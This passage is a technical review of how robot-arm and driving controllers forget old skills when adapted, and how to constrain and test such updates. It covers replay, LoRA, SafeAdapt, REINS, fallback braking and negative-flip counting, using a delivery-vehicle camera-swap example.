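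The loss does not always ruin control. An ordinary VLA built on the same Qwen3-VL model succeeded in 55.2% of trials on four simulated arm tasks, close to the 57.1% that Yu and colleagues list for π₀.₅. Preserving the original features still helped. When Yu and colleagues added a second, frozen copy of the vision-language model, whose features the controller could use at every layer, success rose to 64.5%. With a trainable second copy, success was only 58.8%, so the gain did not come from the extra size alone. With a smaller vision-language model, success was 52.5% for the ordinary VLA, 58.4% with a frozen second copy and 49.0% with a trainable one.

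On a real arm, the frozen copy raised successes from 22 to 28 out of 30 with familiar blocks and from 9 to 15 with a block of a new colour. The equal gains suggest that the original features helped with control generally, since general knowledge should have helped most with unfamiliar objects. Running two large models also takes more computation. Yu and colleagues trained a single model to reproduce the combined model's features, and it reached 58.4% in simulation, retaining about a third of the full gain.

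### Does a different data format prevent the loss?

Hancock and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a mismatch between robot data and the text and images that the model saw in pretraining. Their remedy is to write actions as ordinary language. Another model, Gemini, divides each recorded demonstration into steps and describes each one in words, followed by the movements as numbers in plain text. They then train the vision-language model Gemma 3 on the result using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two small matrices B and A:

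W′ = W + BA

The resulting controller kept more than 85% of Gemma's score on each of the twelve question tests. However, the study's own control experiment suggests that this was mostly due to LoRA. A second version was trained in the same way, but with the digits in the actions replaced by ten of the model's least likely symbols. It scored higher than the plain-text version on five of the twelve tests and lower on seven, so it had not forgotten much either.

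The text format helped the robot use its knowledge. When asked to pick up the object above a picture of a cartoon character, the plain-text version succeeded in 60% of 30 trials and the version with unlikely symbols in 30%. But generating one set of actions took a median of 6.1 s, and a vehicle at walking pace would travel more than 8 m in that time.

LoRA does not always prevent forgetting. In the March simulations, π₀ also used LoRA for its language and action parts, with the vision encoder fully trainable, and still lost 56 to 70 points without replay. A model that keeps its ability to answer questions about pictures may still lose earlier robot skills.

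### Old and new data in driving

Driving models benefit from replay too. In *LoRD* (Diehl, Karkus and colleagues, 2024), planners trained in one set of places adapt to another using labelled expert driving. One planner moved from Boston and Pittsburgh to Singapore, and a motorway prediction model moved from six German locations to a seventh. The method adds a small correction to the output of the network's last stage:

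ŷ = y + BAz

where y is the original output and z the internal features. The correction starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as before. Diehl and colleagues also mixed old data into the fine-tuning set, which improved every adaptation method they tested.

The reported forgetting, measured by errors in predicted motorway positions, was up to 23.33% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. The closed-loop driving score in the new city rose by 9.93%. Both figures are relative improvements, and the closed-loop test used only 80 scenes per domain. Open-loop and closed-loop performance also differed greatly, so a low path error on old recordings is not enough to show that a vehicle has kept its old driving ability.

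### Why the average hides lost safety behaviour

None of these studies reports separately on rare safety behaviour, and its loss would barely change an average. Suppose the delivery vehicle's operator tests both versions of the controller in 1,000 situations, including 20 in which somebody steps into the vehicle's path. The old version handles 931 of the 980 ordinary situations and 19 of the 20 dangerous ones. The updated version handles 951 of the ordinary situations and 9 of the dangerous ones. Overall success rises from 95.0% to 96.0%, but failures to respond to a person rise from one to eleven.

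A retention table, with invented numbers here, would reveal the problem:

| Situation | Minutes in the log | Test cases | Old version passes | Updated version passes | Passed before, fails now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight pavement | 410 | 500 | 490 | 494 | 2 |
| Turns and kerbs | 160 | 320 | 301 | 310 | 4 |
| Rain or darkness | 30 | 160 | 140 | 147 | 5 |
| Person steps into the path | Under 1 | 20 | 19 | 9 | 10 |
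| All | 600 | 1,000 | 950 | 960 | 21 |

The second column shows where to look for losses, because the update has little or no data from those situations. The last column counts negative flips, which are cases that the old version passed and the updated version fails. A comparison of totals would miss them. In rain or darkness, for example, the updated version passes seven more cases overall but fails five that the old version passed.

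Rare situations need more test cases than they would get in proportion to their frequency. If the adapted controller passes all 20 dangerous cases, its true failure rate on such cases could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. With 60 passes out of 60, the upper limit falls to about 5%. Staged encounters can supply the extra cases.

Testing whether the updated controller can still handle snow is harder in June. The operator can run the previous winter's old-camera recordings through both the original and updated controllers, but the updated one may do badly just because the images come from the old camera. To check for this, the operator can also run old-camera recordings of dry pavements. If the updated controller still plans well on those but not on the snow recordings, it has probably lost some ability specific to snow.

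### What changes without labels

All five of these studies adapted models with labelled demonstrations or expert driving. A self-supervised update should forget less in some ways, because the delivery vehicle's task stays the same, whereas the robot arms had to learn new tasks. The evidence on updates without labels is mixed. TEMPO's walking robots still walked normally after the extra load came off, but the classifiers that Rusak and colleagues adapted by entropy minimisation became less accurate on ordinary photographs.

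A self-supervised loss protects less against forgetting than a supervised loss does. If labelled data include a vehicle braking for a pedestrian, the supervised loss rises when the updated model fails to brake in that scene. A self-supervised loss on an unlabelled log of the same scene may not rise, because it contains no term for the correct action. Self-supervised training can therefore damage even abilities that the new data cover, in addition to those outside the data, which labelled fine-tuning also leaves unprotected.

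Replay can supply part of the missing protection without human labels. The operator runs the old controller on old-camera images, stores its plans, and trains the updated one to reproduce them:

L(θ) + β · average of ‖π(o_old; θ) − π(o_old; θ_old)‖²

where L is the self-supervised loss on the new recordings and β sets the strength of the replay term. None of the five studies tested this combination. It would preserve the old controller's mistakes as well as its abilities, so the operator should leave out scenes that it handled badly. The two-arm results suggest giving encounters with pedestrians a larger share than they have in the recordings. Replay only discourages forgetting, whereas methods such as SafeAdapt limit the update itself.

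Replay can interfere with adaptation when the new camera is mounted higher than the old one. The same picture then corresponds to a greater distance, so the replay term would train the controller to produce the old plan where the new camera needs a different one. As in the one-weight example, no setting of the weights could produce both plans from the same picture. The operator therefore has to correct for the height in the input before mixing the two sets of images, or use a separate encoder for each camera, trained on matched pairs.

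All of this depends on having recordings from the old camera, which an operator who bought the controller may never have saved. The operator can easily record ordinary streets again by mounting the old camera beside the new one, but can't re-record last winter's snow. The vehicle should therefore store recordings routinely, long before anyone plans to replace the camera.

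## Limiting what an update can change

An operator without stored winter recordings to replay can still restrict the update itself. Restrictions range from the weakest, which only limit which weights can change, to the strongest, which are applied outside the model and hold regardless of its weights.

### Choosing which parameters to train

| Trainable part | What the update cannot change | What it gives up |
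|---|---|---|
| Normalisation layers | All other weights | It can only rescale and shift signals that the network already computes |
| Small added adapters, such as LoRA | The original weights, so removing the adapters restores the old controller exactly | It may lack the capacity to correct a large shift |
| Encoder only | The action that follows from any given features | It can correct only indirectly for a vehicle that responds differently to commands |
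| Action module only | The features that follow from any given image | It cannot recover details that the encoder discards |

None of these guarantees covers how the controller drives, because the signals into or out of the frozen part may no longer match the rest of the network.

The loss also limits which parts of the controller an update can change. PAD and ILA compute their losses without the action head, so neither loss can train it. Losses based on entropy, pseudo-labels or plans from a second camera use the head's output, so they can train the head or the layers before it.

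Kim, Kim and Gong (2026), in *VLA-ZO*, compared the options on π₀.₅ after moving the camera in the LIBERO simulations. They wanted an update that would fit in the memory of a robot's own computer, so they estimated gradients without backpropagation:

ĝ = (1/q) Σⱼ [ L(λ + εzⱼ) − L(λ − εzⱼ) ] / (2ε) · zⱼ

Here λ stands for the trainable parameters, zⱼ is a random direction and ε is a small number. For each of q directions, the program moves the parameters slightly that way and then the opposite way, and compares the two losses. More directions give a better estimate but take longer.

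| What the update trained | Trained parameters (millions) | Success, small shift (%) | Medium (%) | Large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 86.2 | 51.4 | 7.2 |
| Adapters in the vision encoder, q = 16 | 4.71 | 88.6 | 53.3 | 27.8 |
| DART, an earlier method that trains far more parameters, q = 16 | 3,353 | 89.5 | 58.9 | 14.3 |
| Adapters in the action module, q = 16 | 1.25 | 88.5 | 59.8 | 26.2 |
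| Adapters in the action module, q = 64 | 1.25 | 87.6 | 66.4 | 36.8 |

Adapters in the encoder and in the action module did about equally well on average when they had the same number of directions. Changing the action module helps with a displaced camera, possibly because the errors that Lyu and colleagues measured were mainly in the length of the robot's movements, which an action module could learn to correct.

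Freezing the vision and language part also saved time. Its output for each training image never changes, so the software can compute it once and store it. With q = 16, the action-side update took 25 minutes, while the vision-side update took almost 12 hours.

However, the method is supervised. Kim and colleagues trained on five expert demonstrations rendered from the new viewpoint, with the correct action for each of 1,085 frames. They also used some of the simulated starting positions to choose the learning rate. The delivery vehicle's ten-hour log could not supply the correct action for each frame.

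Both updates lowered success on some tasks. When Kim and colleagues added blur to the medium shift, the action-side update with q = 16 raised average success from 49.2% to 51.1%, but lowered success on one of the four task groups from 50.5% to 46.0%. The vision-side update lowered success on another group from 84.0% to 70.8%. Their main results are all for shifted cameras, so they do not show whether the adapted models still worked from the original viewpoint.

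### Why a small update can change the driving a lot

DART trained about 2,700 times as many parameters as the action-side adapters, yet with the same q it raised success under the large shift by 7 points, while the adapters raised it by 19. The number of trained parameters is therefore a poor measure of how much behaviour will change. For a small update Δθ, the change in the controller's output is roughly

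π(o; θ + Δθ) − π(o; θ) ≈ Σᵢ (∂π/∂θᵢ) Δθᵢ

so one parameter to which the output is very sensitive can matter more than a million others.

Normalisation layers contain many such parameters. For each signal x, each layer computes y = γx + β. Suppose one signal is x = 2 when a person is close, and the action head brakes whenever y exceeds 1.5. With γ = 1 and β = 0, y is 2 and the vehicle brakes. If an update changes only γ, lowering it to 0.7, y falls to 1.4 and the vehicle keeps going. Real networks spread information over many signals, but the damage from the ten noisy images in the DUA experiment came from changes to normalisation statistics alone.

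Limiting how far each weight can move helps only if the operator knows what distance is safe. P²-TTA's clipping limits each step but lets the weights drift over a long run. A fixed limit around the old weights would prevent that drift, but a guessed limit could still allow the change from 1 to 0.7.

### Learning with a safety cost or a teacher

Several methods restrict behaviour more directly by measuring how dangerous it is. They need a reward for doing the task, a cost for unsafe situations, or both, and the delivery vehicle's log contains neither.

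Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained a robot arm's controller in a randomised simulation and continued training on the real arm. At each update, the method compares the average safety cost with a limit:

- If the cost is clearly above the limit, the update only reduces the cost.
- If it is clearly below, the update only increases the reward.
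- Near the limit, the update combines both gradients. If they point in conflicting directions, the method first removes the conflicting part of each. The reward gradient g_r, for example, becomes g_r − (g_r · g_c / ‖g_c‖²) g_c, where g_c is the gradient that lowers the cost.

An EWC penalty also keeps the controller near its original weights. In a reaching task with four targets, controllers that continued training on the reward alone learned to move faster, overshot the target and ran into the joint limits. Adding the safety cost prevented most of this, but without EWC the controller did much better on the current target than on the other three. Only the controller trained with both the safety cost and EWC improved on the original across all four targets, but it adapted more slowly after the target changed.

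This adaptation was cautious because Josifovski and colleagues tightened the cost limit on the new system to 10% of its value in the original training. The tighter limit reduced the gain in reward, since the arm sometimes met it by slowing down or not approaching the target. A delivery vehicle could similarly avoid collisions by not crossing roads.

In a grasping task, success on the real arm rose from 20% to 60% over five training seeds. Every reported rate is a multiple of 20%, which is consistent with one grasp per seed, so the improvement may be just two more successful grasps. The method assumes that real conditions lie within the range of the randomised simulation, and it cannot automatically detect when they do not. It limits the average cost, so individual accidents remain possible.

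A teacher can intervene before the accident happens. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, trained a teacher for simulated motorway driving and used it to supervise a student that learned lane changing in a different environment. The cost of following another vehicle at distance d and speed v is

c = max(0, 1 − d / (1.2 s · v))

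so a car 12 m behind another at 20 m/s has a cost of 0.5. When the cost exceeds a threshold, the teacher's action replaces the student's. The method adjusts the threshold as the student's recent driving becomes safer.

In medium traffic, the trained student crashed in 1% of test episodes, compared with 6% when training used a fixed intervention setting and 3% when the source policy was only fine-tuned. The teacher also crashed in 1%, but it drove more slowly and its average reward was 30.4, compared with the student's 47.3. With recorded motorway traffic around the car, the student's crash rate rose to 9%, close to the 10% after fine-tuning alone.

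The accompanying theorem offers little protection. It limits how far the return G, the discounted total reward, can differ between the supervised student and the teacher:

|G_supervised − G_teacher| ≤ √2 (1 − ω) R √(−ln δ) / (1 − γ)²

R is the largest reward per step, δ the student's lowest probability for any action, γ the discount factor and ω the share of the disagreement between student and teacher that the interventions remove. With five actions, δ is at most 0.2. With the paper's γ of 0.99, the bound is then below the largest possible return, 100R, only if ω exceeds 99.4%, which means the teacher has to make almost every decision on which the two differ. Huang and colleagues state that the result does not guarantee that the driver meets the safety limit.

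The teacher in these experiments received the positions and speeds of other vehicles directly, so it could still judge those vehicles in the new environment. The delivery vehicle's old controller would be a poor teacher if it had to use the new camera, but it could supervise the updated controller if the old camera stayed on the vehicle during the trial.

### SafeAdapt: a certified range for each parameter

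*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) calculates in advance how far each weight can move without making the controller choose an unsafe action in its old task. The method starts with a rule that labels an action unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. In Frozen Lake, where a simulated agent must reach a goal on a grid without falling into holes, moving into a hole is unsafe. A state is safety-critical if at least one available action is unsafe.

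The method then works in three stages:

1. It lists every safety-critical state in the old task, together with the safe actions there.
2. It finds the largest box around the old weights within which the controller's most probable action is safe in every listed state. The box allows each weight θᵢ to vary between θᵢ* − αᵢ and θᵢ* + αᵢ, where θᵢ* is its old value.
3. It trains on the new task with any gradient-based method. After each step, it moves any weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

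Checking every combination of weights in the second stage is impossible, so the method uses interval bound propagation, which calculates lower and upper limits on each signal in the network. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input between 1 and 2, their product lies between 0.9 and 2.2. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives limits on the output. The limits become looser with depth because the calculation allows for the worst cases at every layer, even though they may never occur together.

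The method also needs a quantity that it can optimise smoothly. It uses the total probability of all safe actions and requires, in every listed state,

total probability of safe actions > M / (1 + M)

where M is the largest number of safe actions in any such state. With three safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold is 0.75. The best safe action must then have a probability above 0.25, and the unsafe one must be below 0.25, so the controller chooses a safe action. A controller can be safe without meeting this condition, so the box may be smaller than necessary. Subject to the condition, the method maximises Σ ln αᵢ, which makes the box's volume as large as possible.

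The proof guarantees a safe choice in every safety-critical state of the old task, after every training step, under four assumptions:

- The task has a finite list of states and actions.
- Every safety-critical state has at least one safe action.
- The old controller already passes the probability threshold.
- The controller always takes its most probable action.

The second assumption would be hard to meet on a vehicle. If a pedestrian is too close for the vehicle to stop in time or steer around them, no action is safe, so the labels would have to account for outcomes more than one step ahead.

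### The Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple results

Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with unconstrained training and with EWC, using ten seeds for each. In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects good apples on a 5 × 5 grid and must avoid poisoned ones. The second task moves the holes or the apples.

| Environment and method | Safe choice in critical states, old task (%) | Safe episodes, old task (%) | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
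|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, original controller | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake, unconstrained | 88 | 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94 | 60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100 | 100 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, original controller | 100 | 100 | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Poisoned Apple, unconstrained | 93 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
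| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

On the frozen lake, a controller that was safe in 88% of critical states completed only 10% of episodes safely, because the few states where it chose badly were on its route. In Poisoned Apple, the other methods' agents would also have acted unsafely in some states, but they never reached them. SafeAdapt's advantage there would matter only if the agent later started somewhere else or took a different route.

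SafeAdapt preserved safety but not necessarily performance. Its reward on the old apple task fell by more than half, as it did with unconstrained training. The proof doesn't guarantee success on the new task either, since the box may contain no controller that can do it. On an 8 × 8 lake, SafeAdapt's average reward on the new task was 0.88, compared with 1.00 for both EWC and unconstrained training. On the old task, however, only 12% of episodes were safe with EWC, and none were with unconstrained training.

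The comparison with EWC uses a single penalty strength, 5,000, in both environments. A stronger penalty might have protected more of the old behaviour, but it still would not have guaranteed that protection.

### Would the guarantee cover a new camera?

SafeAdapt's guarantee mostly does not apply to the delivery vehicle after the camera swap. It covers what the network does with inputs from the old task, but the new camera produces different images of the same street. A controller could brake for every pedestrian in the old camera's images and miss the same pedestrians in the new ones.

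Calculating the box for the new camera's images would require labels marking which actions are unsafe in each image. It would also require the old controller to be safe on those images already, which the operator doubts. If the controller isn't safe on them, the algorithm stops without returning a box.

Images create another difficulty because they cannot all be listed. The operator could instead certify behaviour on a few thousand recorded images, such as approaches to people and kerbs. The guarantee would hold only for those exact images, not for one taken a moment later, so it would work as a strict regression test built into training. None of these experiments tested this on camera images. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 64 or 256 units, whereas the action adapters alone in VLA-ZO have 1.25 million parameters.

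Many planners also output a path rather than choose one of four moves. Hydra-MDP does choose, but from 8,192 paths. If 8,000 of them were safe in some scene, SafeAdapt would require their combined probability to exceed 99.98%, which would probably leave very little room for adaptation.

The clipping step needs no rewards, so an operator could combine it with a self-supervised loss to protect certified behaviour on the old camera's images, for example when one model has to serve vehicles with both cameras. As with replay, the operator would have to correct for the height first.

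### REINS: adding rules instead of changing weights

Another way to protect a model's weights is not to update any of them. *REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead stores what a driving planner learns in a database of rules. The planner chooses between changing lane left or right, speeding up, slowing down and continuing as before. A rule might recommend slowing down when the time to collision falls below some threshold.

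When the stored rules cover a scene, the software ranks the actions they recommend and predicts the next few moments for the best-ranked ones with a learned model of traffic. It chooses the action with the best predicted outcome. When no rule applies with enough confidence:

1. A large language model proposes a new rule.
2. The software sets the rule's thresholds from recent data.
3. It predicts what would happen if the vehicle followed the recommendation.
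4. It stores the rule only if all of the rule's conditions hold at every predicted step.

If the check fails, the planner uses its best existing recommendation. If there is none, it alerts a person and takes the action with the longest predicted time to collision. Proposing and checking a rule takes about 1.6 s, but this runs in the background while the vehicle follows a fallback action that takes 2.6 ms to compute.

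When Cui and colleagues tested the method on a simulated motorway, the database grew from 88 to 145 rules over 1,000 episodes. Collisions occurred in 5.67% of episodes with the new rules and in 9.63% with the original database frozen. Each episode lasted only 20 seconds, in deliberately difficult traffic, and they state that these rates are not good enough for deployment.

A person can read the rules and delete a bad one. In an audit, 54 of the 57 new rules were consistent with driving guidelines, and the other three were too specific. But the planner can learn only what a rule can express with the available measurements and five actions.

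Adding a rule can also affect scenes that the old rules handled. The software combines the scores fᵢ of all rules that recommend the same action as

1 − Πᵢ (1 − fᵢ)

before comparing actions. If an old rule recommends slowing down with a score of 0.6 and two new ones recommend speeding up with 0.4 each, speeding up gets 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 and ranks higher. The predicted outcomes still decide between the top-ranked actions, so this need not change the driving, but a growing database does not guarantee that earlier decisions stay the same.

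The checks depend on the accuracy of the traffic model and its inputs. When Cui and colleagues replaced the learned model with the assumption that every vehicle keeps its speed, the collision rate rose to 8.47%. Their main experiments gave the planner exact positions and speeds. REINS therefore doesn't solve the delivery vehicle's camera problem, because a rule about the distance to a pedestrian doesn't help if the perception system gets that distance wrong.

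### Limits outside the model

A separate braking system can protect people even if the updated controller fails completely. On the delivery vehicle, a rangefinder with its own processor could measure the gap ahead and apply the brakes when the gap becomes shorter than the stopping distance plus a margin. At speed v, with a delay t and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

d_stop = v t + v² / (2a)

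With a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the vehicle needs about 1.2 m to stop from 1.4 m/s, but less than 0.5 m from 0.7 m/s. A limiter in the motor controller can enforce the lower speed regardless of the model's output. This makes journeys longer, but the limit can be raised as evidence accumulates during a staged release.

The braking system must not depend on the new camera or on the controller's features, because otherwise one fault could disable both the braking system and the controller. Even then, a forward-facing rangefinder may miss a kerb edge that drops away, and braking cannot prevent a collision with someone who steps out closer than the stopping distance.

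Anisimov and colleagues point out that software which overrides unsafe actions can hide that a controller no longer acts safely on its own. The operator should therefore log every override. If overrides happened once a week before the update and happen daily afterwards, the controller has probably got worse, even if nobody has been hurt.

Restoring the saved old version brings back known behaviour, provided that the operator has saved everything that affected it: the weights, normalisation statistics, action scaling, image preprocessing and calibration. But that behaviour may be bad with the new camera. The old version is a suitable fallback only if it has passed supervised trips using the new camera with the height correction switched on. Otherwise the fallback is to stop and call the attendant.

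Josifovski and colleagues mention a more capable alternative, in which a teacher based on a physical model checks the learner's actions and coordinates with it. Building such a teacher requires knowledge of the particular machine, though a simple controller that brakes to a stop may be enough for a slow vehicle.

The operator should write down the conditions for falling back before the first trip. The thresholds in this example are invented:

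| Condition | Immediate response | Before the updated controller drives again |
|---|---|---|
| The latest image is more than 0.3 s old, or the image has frozen | Brake to a stop | The camera passes its checks |
| The separate brake operates because the planned path was blocked | Stop, then return at half speed with the attendant in control | The operator reviews the recording |
| The brake operates for this reason three times in one day | Take the vehicle out of service | The operator finds the cause and repeats the closed-loop tests |
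| The vehicle reaches snow or another condition that the tests did not cover | Stop where it does not block the pavement | The attendant moves it to a tested route |

Stopping is not always safe, for instance halfway across a road, where the vehicle may have to finish crossing slowly under the attendant's control. The vehicle should stay in fallback until a person clears it. If it returned to normal driving as soon as the warning disappeared, it could switch back and forth at every doubtful frame. For the same reason, the operator should change model versions only while the vehicle is stationary.

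## Testing the adapted controller before use

The fallback rules limit the harm a bad update can do, but the operator should find most faults before the vehicle carries its first parcel. The amount of testing this requires depends on which earlier results still apply.

### Which earlier evidence still holds

Any result that depends on the controller's behaviour applies only to the weights it was obtained with. Freezing the action head doesn't keep such results valid, because the head now receives different features.

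| Evidence | Status after the weights change |
|---|---|
| Stopping distance with the separate rangefinder and brake | Still valid |
| Speed limit in the motor controller | Still valid |
| Camera calibration and height correction | Still valid if nobody has moved the camera |
| Time from image to plan | Probably valid if the network's structure is the same, and quick to measure again |
| List of hazards and test scenarios | Still useful, but needs additions for the new camera |
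| Pass rates, takeovers and near misses | Must be produced again |
| Behaviour on blurred or dark images | Must be produced again |
| Confidence level at which the vehicle calls the attendant | Must be set again |

The hazard list needs additions because the camera was raised, regardless of any change to the weights. With the same lens pointing the same way, the nearest visible ground is 1.5 times as far from the camera as before. A small dog close to the front wheels may now be below the edge of the image, and retraining can't make it visible.

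The old controller's results are a useful baseline only if the operator measures them again with the new camera and the height correction. Otherwise a comparison would mix the effect of the update with that of the camera.

### The old test suite and the labelled sample

The easiest test is to run the updated controller through the old test suite, starting with basic checks such as whether the right weights load and whether an output of 1 still means the same speed. The driving scenarios come next. Their images come from the old camera, so the operator should record the scenarios again with the new one where possible. If the controller fails on the remaining old images, the operator should investigate but need not reject it automatically, since the vehicle may never receive such images again.

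The suite should also include slightly altered images, because an updated controller may still brake for a pedestrian in the original image but miss the same pedestrian when the image is a little darker. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) considers losses of robustness as well as losses of accuracy.

The second test uses the attendant's hand-driven sessions that the operator kept out of the adaptation data. These show whether the controller plans well from the new camera on routes and days it did not train on. Frames within a session are correlated, so the margin of error should come from variation between sessions. If it rained during two of ten sessions, the operator has only two independent observations of driving in rain.

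### How well open-loop scores predict driving

The labelled sample produces open-loop scores. The usual one, path error, is a poor predictor of how well a controller drives. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and closed-loop driving score, but the seven pairs of results they list give −0.14. UniAD, the model with the smallest path error, had the second-lowest driving score. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a small network using only the car's speed and acceleration achieved path errors among the lowest on nuScenes.

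*DriveE2E* (2025) reports a similar mismatch among five driving models. VAD had the lowest average path error, 0.89 m, but UniAD drove best in closed loop, with a success rate of 47%. The model with the largest path error also drove worst, so the open-loop test gave some information about closed-loop driving. *DriveE2E* uses more varied driving than nuScenes, which may have made the test more informative. The delivery vehicle's labelled sample should likewise include plenty of turns, crossings and encounters with people.

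Scores that check specific kinds of mistake do better. Wang and colleagues calculated how well each part of the NAVSIM score predicted the closed-loop score of eight models:

| Open-loop measure | Rank correlation with closed-loop score |
|---|---|
| Progress along the route | 0.83 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.45 |
| All NAVSIM measures combined | 0.90 |

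The collision measure was the weakest predictor, partly because all eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, too close together to rank them well. With so few models, 0.45 could also be due to chance. The closed-loop score also depends on how heavily its rules penalise each fault, so these results don't show that progress matters more than collisions. Under one version of the rules, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5 and driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.7, so two penalties for slowness lower the score slightly more than hitting a person does. Another version leaves out the penalty for slow driving, which raised one model's score from 65.89 to 73.86. Wang and colleagues mainly used this second version for the eight models, which casts doubt on their explanation that slow-driving penalties lowered the overcautious model's score. An operator should report collisions,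 near misses and progress separately.

Open-loop scores may be more informative for comparing the old and updated controllers than for comparing controllers of different designs, because the old and updated controllers share a design. Wang and colleagues cite work by the robotaxi company Waymo in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures followed a power law as models of one design received more data and computing power. That finding may not extend to self-supervised updates, which can improve one score much more than another. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, adaptation recovered 36.4% of the path accuracy lost to image noise but only 9.3% of the lost NAVSIM score. The choice of score does not entirely explain this gap, because the two tests also used different recordings and adaptation schedules.

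*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* adds that open-loop scores often penalise valid alternatives, such as passing a bollard on the left when the recorded driver passed it on the right. It recommends at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other road users react.

### Counting negative flips

The third test runs the old and updated controllers through the same scenarios and counts the negative flips, which are scenarios that only the old controller passes. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the fraction of all cases that are negative flips.

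Suppose that the old controller fails 50 of 1,000 scenarios and the updated one fails 45:

| | Updated version passes | Updated version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 930 | 20 | 950 |
| Old version fails | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 955 | 45 | 1,000 |

The update fixed 25 failures and introduced 20, so the negative flip rate is 2%. A 10% drop in failures looks like progress, but only the 45 scenarios with changed results say anything about which version is better. If the update made no overall difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 25 to 20 would be

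p = 2 · Σₖ₌₂₅⁴⁵ C(45, k) / 2⁴⁵ ≈ 0.55

where C(45, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 45 scenarios. A result this favourable or this unfavourable would therefore occur more than half the time by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from 0.8 percentage points more failures to 1.8 points fewer. With 45 changed results, at least 30 would have to be fixes before the two-sided p fell below 0.05.

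A smaller p would not measure how serious the new failures are. Nineteen of the 20 might be clipped kerbs and the other a failure to detect a child, so somebody has to review each one. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also measures the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips. Here that share is 20/45, so 44% of the remaining failures would not have occurred with the old version.

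Evidence from language and image models suggests that such flips are common. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more of them when an update to a language model brought a smaller gain, and small gains are typical of adaptation without labels. The reviewer also can't look only at cases in which the controller was unsure. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that even an image classifier's confident, correct predictions can become wrong after a slight shift in the boundary between classes.

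Some flips are random variation between runs. Wang and colleagues put this variation at about 5 points of driving score for the same model in the CARLA simulator. If that is the standard deviation, the operator would need about eight runs of each version to distinguish a 5-point difference from chance. To measure the variation directly, the operator can run the old controller through all 1,000 scenarios twice. If its result changes in 30 of them, chance could explain most of the 45 changes.

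The operator should then repeat each scenario whose result changed, several times with both versions of the controller. Repeating only the 20 new failures would make the update look better than it is, because some would pass by chance, while scenarios that the update had only appeared to fix would go unchecked. For every failure that recurs, the reviewer should record what happened, how badly it could have ended and whether other scenarios share the cause.

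### Can a simulator stand in for the street?

The updated controller can make mistakes in closed-loop simulation without hurting anyone. The simulator has to reproduce the new camera's height, lens, colours and noise, because the old camera's images would not test the controller on the input it was adapted to. Most studies that check simulators against reality use robot arms.

In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built simulated copies of six real scenes from short videos. They used Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured discs that a program can render from any viewpoint. Each scene took less than 20 minutes of human work. They ran each VLA 20 times in the real scenes and 50 times in the copies. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. Scores on the LIBERO benchmark were far less useful,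 because nearly all the VLAs succeeded in 90 to 95% of its tasks even though some did well and others badly on the real robot.

Jain and colleagues obtained the high correlation after fine-tuning every VLA for 1,000 steps on a mixture of its original training data and about 350 demonstrations from other simulated scenes. Without this step, the simulation could not rank the VLAs accurately. But the step would undermine a release test, because the fine-tuned controller differs from the one that would go into service and the extra training might repair the fault that the test should find. An operator who bought a controller probably also lacks the original training data that the step requires.

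*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five VLAs on nine tasks, on real arms and in three simulators. The table gives the rank correlation between simulated and real results under different kinds of change:

| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Instruction | Unseen objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
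| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

The first column matters most for the delivery vehicle because it covers blur, contrast and lighting. VLA-Arena ranked the models perfectly when the instruction changed, but no better than chance when the appearance changed. A simulator that has proved accurate for one kind of change may therefore be useless for another. The individual figures are uncertain, though, because with five models a rank correlation of at least 0.9, positive or negative, occurs by chance about 8% of the time.

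Learned simulators, which predict the next camera image from the robot's action, have given conflicting results. When Jain and colleagues tried the public simulator Ctrl-World, it often predicted events that did not happen when the arm touched an object, and it clearly misranked the VLAs. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real results across eight policies. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations, but the simulated scores were slightly higher than the real ones. With that bias, a controller that fails too often could still pass, even if the simulator ranks controllers correctly. That paper's test also used starting positions from the simulator's own training distribution, so the agreement may be weaker in unfamiliar places.

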